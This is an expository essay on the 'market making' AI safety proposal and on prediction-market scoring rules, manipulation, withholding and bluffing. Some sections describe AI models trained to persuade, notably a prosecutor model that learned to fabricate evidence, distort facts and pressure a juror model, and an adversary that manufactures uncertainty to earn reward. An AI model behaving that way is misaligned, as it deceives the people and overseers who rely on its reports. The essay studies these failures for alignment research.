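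The same problem can arise when there is time to uncover every coin. Suppose there are ten coins, eight of them heads, and ten rounds. If Adv always uncovers one coin per round, H ends with a count of 8, M predicts 8 at the outset, and Adv earns nothing. If Adv instead chooses each round with equal chance between uncovering a coin and doing nothing, five coins stay covered on average, so M's best opening prediction is 6.5. The first round then goes as follows.

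| Adv's first move | Chance | M's new prediction | Adv's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovers a head | 40% | 6.75 | 0.25 |
| Uncovers a tail | 10% | 6.25 | 0.25 |
| Does nothing | 50% | 6.35 | 0.15 |

Adv now earns 0.2 on average in this round. Even doing nothing changes M's prediction, because it leaves one fewer chance to uncover a coin. Adv's behavior harms H, whose final count is on average one and a half heads too low. Adv has manufactured uncertainty without making a false statement, and M can't learn to remove that uncertainty because it comes from Adv's random choices.

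Hubinger objected that such a strategy was highly non-myopic. Shah replied that it gives up no current reward for the sake of later rounds, since Adv earns more in each round than it would under full disclosure, provided that M has adapted to its habits. Hubinger objected to that condition, because by myopia he means taking the action that earns most *given M as it is*. An Adv that chooses its habits for their effect on what M has learnt to expect doesn't qualify, even if it counts only one round's reward. He compared this to the distinction between causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes, and its rivals, which also count what the choice reveals or implies about other predictions and decisions.

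Hubinger's definition helps in the coin example only if Adv has more rounds than coins. Suppose M has learnt to predict on the assumption that Adv uncovers one coin per round, and it predicts 8. If Adv does nothing in the first of exactly ten rounds, one coin will stay covered on that assumption, and M's best prediction falls to 7.7. Adv earns 0.3 while taking M as given. With an eleventh round, the pause would not have changed M's prediction.

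Shah asked in reply how anyone would train an Adv that is myopic in Hubinger's sense. Hubinger suggested starting with a policy-gradient method, which makes a model more likely to repeat rewarded actions. He conceded that this only avoids pushing Adv away from the right kind of myopia, and that a guarantee would need more, such as the oversight penalty. Shah thinks the scheme fails at this step. He guesses that even with unlimited data, capacity and exploration, training on the coin example would not converge on an M that reports the truth. For debate, he thinks one can prove that training models against each other reaches an equilibrium, because one debater's gain is the other's loss. The game between Adv and M isn't zero-sum in this way, and a myopic Adv keeps changing the transcript it will face next without taking that effect into account.

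I think Shah's case is stronger. Each training update may treat M as fixed, but M keeps learning between updates, so repeating an earlier strategy brings Adv less reward. An Adv that always maximises its current reward can therefore keep changing its disclosures before M catches up. The result for H is much the same as if Adv had randomised on purpose.

### A judge who can add only two numbers

Shah also asks how hard a question the scheme could settle when H can check very little. Suppose H wants the sum of 1,000 numbers but can add only two at a time. In a debate, one side states the total and the total of each half. The other side picks the half it disputes, and they repeat the process on that half. After about ten rounds, H has a single number to check. Adv has no opponent, so H can't accept a half as correct because nobody disputed it, and Adv would need on the order of a thousand arguments.

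Hubinger replied that Adv can cite M's predictions in its arguments. Suppose H accepts only two kinds of argument. The first is that the sum of a single number is that number, and the second is that the sum of a list is z because M predicts x for the first half, y for the second, and x + y = z. If M is wrong about a single number, Adv earns a reward for correcting it, so M learns to get those right. The same reward then leads to corrections on pairs, lists of four, and so on. After training, one argument is enough for a list of any length.

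H must trust M's answers to questions that H can't check, even though many of those answers will be wrong during training. Shah points out that the justifications can also be circular. Adv might justify 8 − 5 = 2 by quoting M's prediction that 2 + 5 = 8, and justify that by quoting 8 − 5 = 2. Another participant in the discussion thought correct answers would still spread from simpler questions to harder ones, because an H who understands the system would give more weight to M's answers on simpler cases. Shah accepts this for arithmetic, but for most other questions he sees no obvious way to tell which case is simpler.

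### A belief that is stable and false

All of these objections concern whether M settles on what H would finally believe, but that belief could itself be wrong. Hubinger acknowledges that some false arguments may persuade people more than any true one, even after they have heard every rebuttal. He thinks his scheme probably does better than debate here because it isn't limited to two positions, but he doesn't hold this view strongly. In an extreme case raised in the discussion, Adv's first message persuades H to adopt an answer and read no further, which makes M's prediction perfectly stable whether or not the answer is right.

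Some questions may also take longer to settle than any training run allows. One commenter imagined asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. People have argued about it ever since, and an M trained to predict the verdict after a fixed number of rounds would predict whatever opinion that person held at the cut-off. Hubinger prefers to stop only when M's predictions settle, but says nobody can know in advance how M would handle a question harder than those in its training.

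Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, analyse a related scheme for decisions of any kind. They start with a reader who gives an event a 10% chance. A persuasive claim raises this to 40%, and further context then lowers it to 20%. Judging by the belief they hold at each point, the reader expects the claim alone to improve their logarithmic score by 0.45 bits, but the claim and context together to improve it by only 0.06 bits. A seller paid for this expected improvement therefore leaves out the context.

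Under Adv's reward, the claim earns 0.3 and the context then earns 0.2, so the agent does make the correction, but the misleading claim still earns more. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh instead wait until the end and value each message using everything the reader has learnt. Judged from the final belief of 20%, the claim's move from 10% to 40% lowered the expected score by 0.07 bits and the context's move from 40% to 20% raised it by 0.13 bits, so the agent now loses reward for telling the half-truth.

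They show that in equilibrium the first model sends a message that no later model can profitably overturn, and the later models send nothing. But that message may not be the most useful one. In their example, a correct argument that takes little effort to make would lead the human to a better choice, worth one unit. A rebuttal that also takes little effort defeats it, and answering the rebuttal takes 100 units of effort. No model makes the correct argument, so the human sticks with the worse choice. H's limited reading time could have the same effect in Hubinger's scheme.

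### Prompted models

Few people have followed up the proposal. The Alignment Forum's page on it, *Market making (AI safety technique)*, is a stub that lists three posts. In *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, Holmes (2024) showed that freely available language models could play both roles in a toy version, but did not implement the training.

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, ran the loop with prompts alone on sixteen models. The market maker gives a claim, its reasoning and a probability. The trader replies with one sentence meant to raise or lower that probability as much as possible. The exchange ends after ten judgements, or earlier if the last three probabilities lie within 0.2 of one another. The benchmarks cover common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), everyday dilemmas (Scruples), general knowledge (CommonsenseQA 2.0) and two kinds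 of moral judgement (ETHICS). The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the market maker's first answer to its last.

| Benchmark | GPT models | Qwen models | Llama models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Scruples | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| ETHICS, commonsense | +1.8 | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| ETHICS, justice | −1.0 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

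Results vary considerably around these averages. The Llama models' gain on TruthfulQA comes almost entirely from the 70-billion-parameter model, which improved by 17 points, while the other three improved by an average of one point. Among the GPT and Llama models, accuracy fell in 20 of the 45 model-benchmark pairs. The two open-weight GPT models each lost accuracy on four of the five benchmarks. Gho and colleagues find that medium-sized models tend to benefit most, and suggest this is because they can follow the arguments but still have room to improve.

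Some of the gain may come from the model taking a second look at the question, since the baseline is its own first answer. Gho and colleagues also report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate. The stopping rule is loose enough that a market maker going from 0.58 to 0.49 to 0.40 counts as settled, although its answer has just changed from yes to no.

The experiment provides less evidence about the incentive. Neither model was trained on the reward, so the trader could not learn that withholding or lying increases its reward. Gho and colleagues prompted the trader not to make up information, assumed good faith on both sides, and did not test deceptive traders. The same model played both roles in every run, so the experiment did not cover the situation the scheme is meant for, in which the trader knows more than the market maker. The market maker also gave its own opinion instead of predicting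 a human's verdict.

### Models trained on another model's belief

Other researchers have trained models on rewards close to Adv's. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports that a small model became significantly more persuasive after reinforcement learning against a somewhat larger one. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) also studied how such models persuade, using 1,221 criminal trials from London's Old Bailey, each with a fixed list of evidence. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and had three turns to convince a larger model, which played the juror. The prosecutor's reward was the juror's final probability of conviction minus the starting one, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

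When the juror started at 10%, a hundred training steps raised the four-billion-parameter prosecutor's average shift from 0.49 to 0.86, leaving the juror close to certainty. Meanwhile, the prosecutor went from inventing about one piece of evidence per trial to more than six. It also misrepresented real evidence more often and pressed the juror with lines such as "I urge you to update your belief". Logical argument was also associated with larger shifts, but the reward made no distinction between it and fabrication.

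This setup uses Adv's reward without most of Hubinger's safeguards. The prosecutor could push the juror's prediction in only one direction and planned over three turns, the juror never learnt from being misled, and no later model was rewarded for exposing a lie. The results therefore don't refute market making, but they show how much it would depend on those safeguards.

Wei and colleagues added a penalty of 0.3 for each kind of manipulative or dishonest tactic in a trial, equal to the prosecutor's reward for moving the juror 30 percentage points. After 200 steps, the penalty had cut the number of such tactics by more than half, but the juror's belief shift grew by only about a quarter. Most of the reduction was in coercion, and distortion of the facts was harder to remove.

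Cross-examination relies on the frozen copy of Adv being able to tell that its claim was false. Wei and colleagues tested this ability in prosecutors by asking them whether claims the prosecutors themselves had invented were true. As training progressed, the prosecutors accepted the same inventions as fact more often, and they made more mistakes when asked during the trial than outside it. Extra training in spotting fabrications made them almost always recognize their inventions, but they still used dishonest and coercive tactics about as often as before. A frozen copy with that extra training might at least answer the next Adv truthfully.

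## Traders paid for improving a public forecast

The reward for Wei and colleagues' prosecutors depended only on the juror's belief, not on whether the defendant was guilty. When a question will eventually have a public answer, a payer can instead score each change of belief against that answer. The economist Robin Hanson worked out how to do this for any number of forecasters at once. His *market scoring rule*, described in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003), combines proper scoring rules with betting markets. A proper scoring rule works well for one expert, but a payer who hires ten gets ten forecasts and has to decide how to merge them. A betting market produces a single price, but only if traders can find someone to bet against. If one trader knows something about a question and the others know that they don't, nobody sensible will bet against that trader.

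Under Hanson's rule, the sponsor posts an opening forecast, and anyone can replace the current forecast at any time. Once the outcome is known, each trader receives the score of the forecast they posted minus the score of the forecast they replaced. Each trader therefore covers the score owed to the previous trader, so the sponsor pays only the last one.

*Evidence Markets* (2026) describes such rules as the workhorse of academic research on prediction markets, and the logarithmic version as the most canonical. It pays

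b × log₂(new/old),

where *old* and *new* are the probabilities that the two forecasts gave to what actually happened, and b is a sum of money that the sponsor chooses.

### Three trades on the bridge

Suppose b is $100 and the forecast that the bridge will open by June starts at 50%. Ana has spoken to the site engineer and raises it to 80%. Ben has heard a rumour about a strike and lowers it to 60%. Cleo has seen a safety certificate and raises it to 90%. The table shows their payments, to the nearest ten cents, and what they would earn if they were simply paid $1 for each percentage point of movement.

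| Trader | Change | If the bridge opens | If it doesn't | Paid for movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% to 80% | $67.80 | −$132.20 | $30 |
| Ben | 80% to 60% | −$41.50 | $100.00 | $20 |
| Cleo | 60% to 90% | $58.50 | −$200.00 | $30 |
| Sponsor's total bill | 50% to 90% | $84.80 | −$232.20 | $80 |

If the bridge opens, Ben loses $41.50 for making the forecast worse. A payer who rewarded movement in the forecast would have given him $20 for the same trade. If the bridge doesn't open, Ben is the only trader who makes money, and the sponsor also profits because the final forecast was worse than the first.

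Since traders can lose, Hanson has them deposit their largest possible loss in advance. Ana deposits $132.20, which in effect buys her 200 shares at an average of 66 cents. Each share pays $1 if the bridge opens. Many traders would find the rule easier to use in this form, with an automatic dealer that always quotes a price and raises it as people buy.

### Honesty in a single trade

Ana can't change the forecast she replaces, so her report doesn't affect the score that the rule subtracts from her payment. She therefore maximises her expected payment by maximising the expected score of her new forecast. Because the logarithmic rule is strictly proper, she can do that only by reporting what she believes.

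Her expected profit is $27.80, which is b times the divergence of her belief from the old forecast. She therefore has a reason to trade whenever she disagrees with the forecast. The coin-flipping agent would now lose an average of $32.20 per report.

Ben may have been honest too. If he really believed 60% after taking the earlier trade into account, he expected to make $15.10.

Honest trades don't guarantee that the forecast will reflect everything the traders know. In the Iowa example, neither the caucus-goer nor the analyst, acting alone, can profit by moving the forecast, so it stays at 50%.

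### Splitting trades and the sponsor's bill

Write S(r) for the score of a forecast r once the outcome is in. If the forecasts are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on up to rₙ, the payments add up to

[S(r₁) − S(r₀)] + [S(r₂) − S(r₁)] + … + [S(rₙ) − S(rₙ₋₁)] = S(rₙ) − S(r₀).

The sum adds and subtracts each intermediate score once, so it *telescopes* to the last score minus the first.

The same cancellation applies to one trader's consecutive trades. If Ana pauses at 64% on her way to 80% and the bridge opens, she earns $35.60 and then $32.20, the same $67.80 as before. If she moves the forecast from 50% to 20% and straight back, she earns nothing. Unlike the surveyor, she gains nothing by splitting her move, even across several accounts. This depends on nobody else trading in between, since a rival who reacts to a false price can make posting it profitable.

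Telescoping also limits what the sponsor can lose. The total bill is b × log₂(rₙ/r₀), where both probabilities refer to the outcome that occurred. The final probability can't exceed 1, so the bill can't exceed b × log₂(1/r₀). If the sponsor starts with equal probabilities for n outcomes, r₀ is 1/n and the limit is b × log₂ n. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (Chen and Vaughan, 2010) gives this bound. The limit is $100 for the bridge and $300 for a race with eight horses, however many people trade and however foolish or dishonest they are. A payer who rewards any movement in the forecast has no such limit on the bill.

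Starting from unequal probabilities raises the most the sponsor might have to pay. If the sponsor gives an event a 5% chance and it happens, the bill can reach $432. But Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, shows that a sponsor who starts from their own beliefs expects to pay at most b times the entropy of those beliefs, which is about $29 here. If traders remove only part of the uncertainty, a sponsor who accepts the final forecast expects to pay b times the fall in entropy, which is the information gained. Traders can't expect to profit by faking this gain, because their pay depends on the outcome.

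### Traders with too little money

The argument for honesty assumed that Ana could afford the deposit. With only $50, she can still move the forecast towards her belief, but only from 50% to about 65%, because moving it further would risk more money than she has.

With three or more outcomes, even that can fail. Suppose three firms are competing for a contract, each starts at one third, and a trader with $50 believes their chances are 60%, 30% and 10%. Her largest possible loss comes from lowering the third firm's probability, and her money runs out when it reaches about 24%. She then does best by dividing the remaining 76% between the other two firms in the ratio she believes, two to one. The forecast becomes 51%, 25% and 24%, which puts the second firm well below her own estimate of 30%.

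*Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* (Fortnow and Sami, 2018) proves that, under mild conditions, no smooth scoring rule for three or more outcomes always leads a trader with limited money to move the forecast straight towards their belief. Traders with different beliefs can also make the same trade. Someone who believed 64%, 32% and 4% would have made the trade above, so later traders couldn't work out her belief even if they knew her budget. The paper proposes a modified rule under which traders deposit their budget and report their full belief, and the forecast then moves part of the way towards that belief.

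### A stake in the price

In *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, Chen, Gao and colleagues imagine that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a market's flu forecast to decide how many vaccines to buy. A vaccine manufacturer might know something useful about the coming season, but it sells more vaccine if the forecast is high.

Let the manufacturer trade last, and suppose that moving the forecast from 0 to 100% would be worth W dollars to it in sales, with smaller moves worth a proportional amount. If it believes p, setting the derivative of its total expected profit to zero gives its best report r:

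r − p = (W/b) × ln 2 × r(1 − r).

The right-hand side is positive for any W above zero, so even a tiny stake leads to some exaggeration. A small exaggeration barely lowers the expected score, while the outside profit rises in proportion to the exaggeration. With b at $100, a manufacturer that believes the probability is 50% and earns $2.70 in sales for each percentage point added to the forecast will report about 80%. It expects to lose $32 in the market and gain $81 in sales.

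A larger b makes lying more expensive. With b at $10,000, the same manufacturer would exaggerate by only half a percentage point, but the sponsor could lose up to $10,000. If a large vaccine order depends on the forecast, the sponsor may have to risk a sum comparable to the profit at stake.

Chen, Gao and colleagues study a market in which a second trader with private information can respond to the manufacturer. If this trader knows about the manufacturer's stake, then under certain conditions the final forecast can still reflect everything both of them know. A manufacturer with evidence of a bad season raises the forecast further than would be worth the cost to one with evidence of a mild season. The second trader can therefore infer the manufacturer's evidence and correct the price. This resembles Michael Spence's model of education, in which able workers acquire costly qualifications because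 less able workers wouldn't find it worthwhile to do the same.

The same market has other equilibria in which the manufacturer makes the same report whatever it knows, so some of its information is lost. If the second trader isn't sure whether the manufacturer has a stake, and the possible stake is large enough, no equilibrium reveals all the information.

### How long a false price lasts

Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested manipulation in a laboratory market in 2006. Traders received different private clues about the value of an asset. In one treatment, half of them also earned a bonus that rose with the asset's median trading price, so they wanted to push the price up regardless of their clues. They tried to, but the other traders accepted lower prices to counteract them, and prices were as accurate as in markets without the bonus. Everyone knew that some traders had this bonus,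 though not which ones, so they could discount high bids in general.

*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a market in which a manipulator's target price is unknown. The manipulator can make prices more accurate on average, because the profit from betting against the manipulator leads more people to become informed. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) presents laboratory evidence against the view that markets withstand manipulation.

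Field evidence is less encouraging than the 2006 experiment. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) placed random bets in 817 markets on Manifold, a site where people bet play money that they could convert into charitable donations. The bets raised the price by five percentage points in some markets and lowered it by five in others, and a third group of markets served as a control. If other traders had corrected these errors, the ten-point gap between the markets with raised prices and those with lowered prices should have disappeared.

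| Time since the bets | Remaining gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 |
| 7 days | 7.5 |
| 30 days | 6.9 |
| 60 days | 5.6 |

Markets with more traders recovered faster. After a week, the gap had closed by 33% in markets with at least the median number of traders and by 17% in the rest. It had closed by 47% in markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting site, and by 23% in the others, although this comparison is based on fewer than a tenth of the markets.

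In a follow-up, Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices by four points on 110 markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars. The effect again faded but remained visible throughout the week. Their bets cost less than $16 per market on average.

The recovery is slow partly because traders reasonably treat a price as evidence. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, if traders adopt the market price as their own belief, nobody corrects the error. But even when traders don't treat the price as evidence, only about 40% of the shock disappears in the baseline simulation, because eleven cautious traders with limited money won't bet enough to undo it.

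The reward for correcting a small error is also tiny. Hanson's pricing formula illustrates this, although Manifold uses a different one. With its parameter b set to $100, a trader who knows that the forecast should be 50% and finds it at 55% expects to make about 70 cents by correcting it, and could lose $13.75. If the forecast were at 80%, the expected profit would be $32.20. Rasooly and Rozzi's five-point shocks were small enough to look plausible and to give others little reason to reverse them, so larger shocks might not last as long.

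*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that many earlier findings of accuracy in prediction markets come from markets that strictly limit how much one person can bet. Polymarket, a large commercial platform, has allowed much bigger positions. In 2024, a French trader bet $45 million there on Donald Trump, temporarily raising Trump's odds. Observers can't tell from the price alone whether such a bet reflects a sincere belief or an attempt to influence voters.

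In experiments by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (*Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, 2021), participants acting as managers underused the information in prices when manipulators were present. They also chose worse policies when they merely suspected manipulation and there was none.

### Traders who can change the outcome

The previous section modelled a trader who buys shares and then alters the event. Chakraborty and Das (2014), in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, study a similar situation under a market scoring rule. Two people, Alice and Bob, each have private information about something and will vote yes or no on it. The market pays according to the average vote, which can be 0, ½ or 1. Alice trades first, when the market's forecast is 50%. Bob may then trade, and then both vote.

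Suppose Alice raises the forecast to 80%, again with b at $100. She now profits from a yes, so Bob knows how she will vote. He has two sensible responses:

- He can raise the forecast to 100% and vote yes. The average vote is 1, and he earns 100 × log₂(1/0.8) = $32.20.
- He can lower it to 50% and vote no. The average vote is ½, so he receives half of what each outcome would pay: 50 × log₂(0.5/0.8) + 50 × log₂(0.5/0.2) = $32.20.

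At 80%, Bob is indifferent between voting with Alice and voting against her, and in equilibrium he votes with her. She earns $67.80, and together they take the whole $100 that the sponsor can lose. If she had tried to earn more by moving the forecast to 90%, Bob would have made $73.70 by voting against her and only $15.20 by agreeing. The $73.70 would have come from her.

The final forecast is perfectly accurate, but only because Alice and Bob have made it come true. Bob's vote doesn't depend on his private information. The sponsor has paid the maximum price for information and received almost none about what Alice and Bob were voting on.

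In the model, Bob votes honestly if he doesn't get to trade. So if Alice thinks he will probably stay out of the market, she does better to forecast his honest vote, and her trade becomes informative. But he has to be very likely to stay out. Under a quadratic scoring rule, if Alice is 75% sure that Bob's private signal is a yes, they collude unless he has more than about a 95% chance of staying out. Chakraborty and Das give a fuller analysis in *Trading On A Rigged Game* and mention Augur, a betting platform where the people who report outcomes can also bet on them.

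Traders appear to have influenced outcomes on a large scale in 2026. In February, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. Someone who holds the contract can buy Bitcoin just before the window closes to try to push the price above its starting level. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) found that after the launch, net order flow on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, jumped by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each window.

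If news had caused the late rush, the new price should have lasted, but in closely contested windows about a quarter of the final move disappeared within ten seconds. Dai and colleagues also examined the tenth of windows with the most unusual late trading. When that trading went against a side whose market price implied at least a 90% chance of winning, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows.

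Dai and colleagues identify 821 likely manipulators among roughly 243,000 accounts. Over about two months, the 821 accounts made $8.2 million in the suspicious windows and broke even in the others, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the suspicious windows. The researchers infer manipulation from this pattern of profits and can't observe anyone's intentions.

Bloomberg reported the findings on 15 July 2026, and two weeks later Polymarket announced that it would change how it settled the contract. Since mid-August it has used the average Bitcoin price over the final 60 seconds, so pushing the price in the last ten seconds has about a sixth of its former effect. The accounts that Dai and colleagues' method flags in the 79 days before the switch made $7.4 million in suspicious windows in those days, and $8,000 over an equally long period afterwards. Their profits would probably have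 fallen somewhat anyway, because the method selects accounts that did well. Better evidence that the change worked is that late trading against the favoured side now succeeds no more often than in normal windows.

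## Withholding and bluffing by traders who can trade twice

Under Hanson's rule, posting a false forecast and then correcting it can be profitable only if somebody else trades in between. The smallest market where this can happen has three rounds, with Alice trading first, Bob second and Alice again third. Each has private information, and both know the order of play and how reliable the other's information is.

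Bob's only trade and Alice's last one will be honest, so Alice's only strategic choice is her trade in round one. If Bob's forecast reveals his information, the final forecast reflects everything both traders know. Their combined expected profit is then fixed because the payments telescope, so Alice wants to leave Bob as small a share as possible.

The examples below use the logarithmic rule with b set to 1, so profits come out in bits.

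### Two engineers and two bidders

Suppose the market on whether the bridge will open by June starts at 50%. Alice and Bob have each spoken to a different engineer. Each engineer is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated.

If Alice reports at once, she moves the forecast to 80% or 20% and expects to earn 0.278 bits. If she waits, Bob moves it to 80% or 20% first. Say he has raised it to 80%. Alice's engineer agrees with Bob's 68% of the time, in which case she raises the forecast to 94% and expects to earn 0.117 bits. Otherwise she lowers it to 50% and expects to earn 0.322 bits. By waiting, she earns 0.182 bits on average, about a third less than if she reports at once.

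Suppose two firms decide independently whether to bid for a contract, and each has a 40% chance of bidding. Alice knows her firm's decision and Bob knows his. The market is on whether *exactly one* firm will bid, and it opens at 48%.

With only her own information, Alice can raise the forecast to 60% if her firm is bidding or lower it to 40% if it isn't, which earns her 0.028 bits on average. If she instead leaves the forecast alone, Bob moves it to 60% or 40%, and she can infer from his move what his firm will do. She then knows the answer, moves the forecast to 0% or 100%, and earns 0.971 bits on average.

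| | Alice reports first | Alice waits | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two engineers | Alice 0.278, Bob 0.182 | Alice 0.182, Bob 0.278 | 0.461 |
| Two bidders | Alice 0.028, Bob 0.971 | Alice 0.971, Bob 0.028 | 0.999 |

Chen and colleagues analyse both kinds of information, combining their results with separate work by Stanko Dimitrov and Rahul Sami. The engineers' answers are independent given the outcome, so someone who already knows whether the bridge will open learns nothing about one answer from the other. This tends to fit cases where the truth is already settled and has left evidence. For example, buyers might each know whether their own copy of a product broke in its first month, which happens 1% of the time if the manufacturer used good materials and 10% of the time if it used bad ones. The firms' decisions are independent without knowing the outcome, and the outcome depends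 on both. Voters who each know only their own vote are in a similar position.

Chen and colleagues prove that honest trading at the first opportunity is the only equilibrium with the first kind of information. Honest trading is not an equilibrium with the second kind if anyone trades more than once.

### Overlap between the signals

Kong and Schoenebeck (2022) explain the difference in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*. Under the logarithmic rule, a trader's expected profit equals the mutual information between the outcome and what the trade reveals, given everything earlier trades revealed.

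Call the outcome W and the two signals A and B. Alice earns I(A; W) by speaking first. By waiting she earns I(A; W | B), the information her signal carries about the outcome for someone who already knows Bob's. The difference is

I(A; W) − I(A; W | B) = I(A; B) − I(A; B | W).

The first term on the right is the information the two signals share, and the second is the information they share once we know the outcome. The engineers' answers share 0.096 bits and the second term is zero, so Alice gains 0.096 bits by speaking first. The firms' decisions share no information, so the first term is zero. But if we know that exactly one firm will bid, either firm's decision determines the other's. The second term averages 0.943 bits, so Alice gains that much by waiting.

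Alice might also reveal part of her signal in round one, perhaps by adding noise, and the rest in round three. Call the first part S. Her total is then

I(S; W) + I(A; W | B, S).

When the signals are independent given the outcome, knowing Bob's signal can only reduce the value of hers, so the second term is at most I(A; W | S). The sum is then at most I(A; W), her profit from revealing everything at once. When the signals are unconditionally independent, knowing Bob's signal can only increase the value of hers, so the first term is at most I(S; W | B). The sum is then at most I(A; W | B), her profit from revealing nothing until the end.

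If one market covers both questions, with four possible results, Alice should report the engineer's answer at once and keep her firm's decision for round three. This earns her 1.249 bits, compared with 1.153 for holding back both and 0.306 for reporting both immediately. Kong and Schoenebeck note that even someone with a single bit of information can do best by releasing some of it early and the rest last.

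### Lying to a trader who believes it

So far Alice has only kept quiet. She could also bluff.

Suppose Bob expects Alice to be honest. In the bridge market, Alice could bluff by posting 20% after hearing a yes. She expects to lose 0.922 bits on that trade. Bob then moves the forecast to 50% or 6%, and she earns 0.809 bits on average by correcting him. The bluff loses her 0.113 bits overall, whereas honesty would have earned her 0.278.

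In the bidding market the same trick is very profitable. If Alice's firm is bidding, she can post 40%, the forecast she would post if it weren't, at an expected loss of only 0.075 bits. Bob then thinks he knows both firms' decisions and becomes certain of the wrong answer. Even if he cautiously posts 99% or 1% instead of 100% or 0%, Alice earns 6.6 bits by correcting him.

Bob loses from this, so he has good reason not to assume that Alice's forecasts are honest. Chen and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which he accounts for the possibility that she is bluffing. Alice and Bob each see the result of their own coin toss, and they trade on whether both coins are heads. Alice's only options for her first move are to report honestly or to bet as though her coin were heads whatever it shows.

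With fair coins, the market opens at 25%, and under their formula Alice is honest two-thirds of the time when she has tails. A forecast of 50% then means that her coin is heads with probability 75%, so if Bob has heads, he moves the forecast to 75% rather than 100%. If Alice has tails, she can move the forecast to zero and earn 0.415 bits. If she bluffs by moving it to 50%, she first loses 0.585 bits. Half the time, Bob has heads and raises the forecast to 75%, and she earns 2 bits by dropping it to zero. Bluffing therefore also earns her 0.415 bits on average, so she has no reason to prefer either option.

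Bluffing pays here because it partly hides Alice's coin, but she can hide it just as well and leave Bob less profit. Given that Alice posted 50%, the chance of two heads is only 37.5%, so Bob could profit by lowering the forecast to 37.5% without looking at his own coin. Chen and colleagues show that a first move that leaves Bob as little profit as possible must satisfy a *consistency condition*, meaning that the forecast Alice posts equals the probability of the event given that she posted it.

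The table compares her options when Bob knows which strategy she is using.

| Alice's strategy in round one | Her expected profit |
|---|---|
| Always honest | 0.311 bits |
| Honest two-thirds of the time, otherwise betting as if she had heads | 0.415 bits |
| The same mixture, but posting 37.5% in place of 50% | 0.445 bits |
| Leaving the forecast at 25% | 0.500 bits |

Silence is the best of the four options, but the restricted game doesn't allow it. *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act* (Gao, Zhang and Chen) shows that when signals are independent, Alice must stay silent on her first move in any equilibrium. The proof assumes that different signals always lead to different forecasts. Strategic traders who understand each other should therefore withhold information, and bluffing should be profitable only against someone who is too trusting.

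### Alice's first move as persuasion

Many pairs of signals are neither independent nor conditionally independent given the outcome. If Alice's signal has two possible values, Gao and colleagues narrow her first move to three candidates. She can be honest, stay silent, or use a mixture in which she always makes a particular forecast after seeing one value and sometimes makes the same forecast after seeing the other.

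*Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (Anunrojwong, Chen and colleagues, 2020) offers a more general method. It treats Alice's first move as a problem of *Bayesian persuasion*, in which a sender chooses a rule for turning what they know into messages, and a receiver who knows the rule updates correctly on each message. Alice is the sender, and she wants the rule that minimises Bob's expected profit.

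Whatever Alice posts in the bidding market, it leaves Bob with some probability q that her firm will bid. His expected profit is then

H(0.4 + 0.2q) − H(q),

where H is entropy. The beliefs that Alice's different messages create must average to the starting belief of 40%, because Bob is a Bayesian, but she is otherwise free to choose them. Bob's profit is 0.028 bits at q = 0.4 and rises to 0.971 bits if he is certain either way. The curve is shaped like a valley, so spreading his beliefs out only helps him, and Alice should send the same message whatever her firm does.

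In the bridge market, let q be the probability that Alice's engineer said yes. Bob's expected profit is

H(0.32 + 0.36q) − 0.722.

This curve is a hill, with 0.278 bits at the starting belief of 50% and 0.182 at either end. Alice should push Bob's belief to the ends by telling him exactly what she heard. If a curve has both hills and valleys, she may do best to reveal only part of her signal.

In standard persuasion problems, the sender commits to a rule in advance. Alice can't, so she could announce one rule and secretly follow another. Anunrojwong and colleagues prove that, to any desired precision, her best rule with commitment is also part of an approximate equilibrium without it. Alice has no reason to stay with a worse rule that Bob expects. If she switches to the best one, he misreads her forecasts, and his mistakes only add to her profit.

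When Alice has tails and posts 37.5%, the forecast isn't her belief, because she knows that two heads are impossible. But Bob knows how often she does this, so his interpretation is right on average. She has hidden some information from him without giving him a false picture of the odds. It would be a lie in the usual sense only if Bob were wrong about the rule she follows.

Finding the best rule can take a lot of computation. One of the paper's methods considers only beliefs on a grid and calculates how often Alice should create each one. A grid in steps of one percentage point contains 101 beliefs if Alice has two possible signals, and more than four trillion if she has ten. Anunrojwong and colleagues also give efficient methods for some cases where Bob has few possible signals, but they don't solve the three-round game in general.

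### Rushing and delaying with many traders

In *Informational Substitutes*, Chen and Waggoner (2017) extend the analysis to any number of traders and any strictly proper scoring rule. They measure the value of a signal by how much it improves a decision or a forecast's expected score. By this measure, the engineers' answers are substitutes and the firms' decisions are complements.

Since traders can reveal their information in part or with noise, Chen and Waggoner need a strong version of these terms. Signals are strong substitutes if each loses value as the trader learns more about the others, even when the extra knowledge is only a noisy hint. Strong complements gain value in the same way. As long as traders can read each other's signals from honest forecasts, two results follow:

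- If the signals are strong substitutes, traders rush. In every equilibrium, each reports honestly before the next newcomer gets a first turn.
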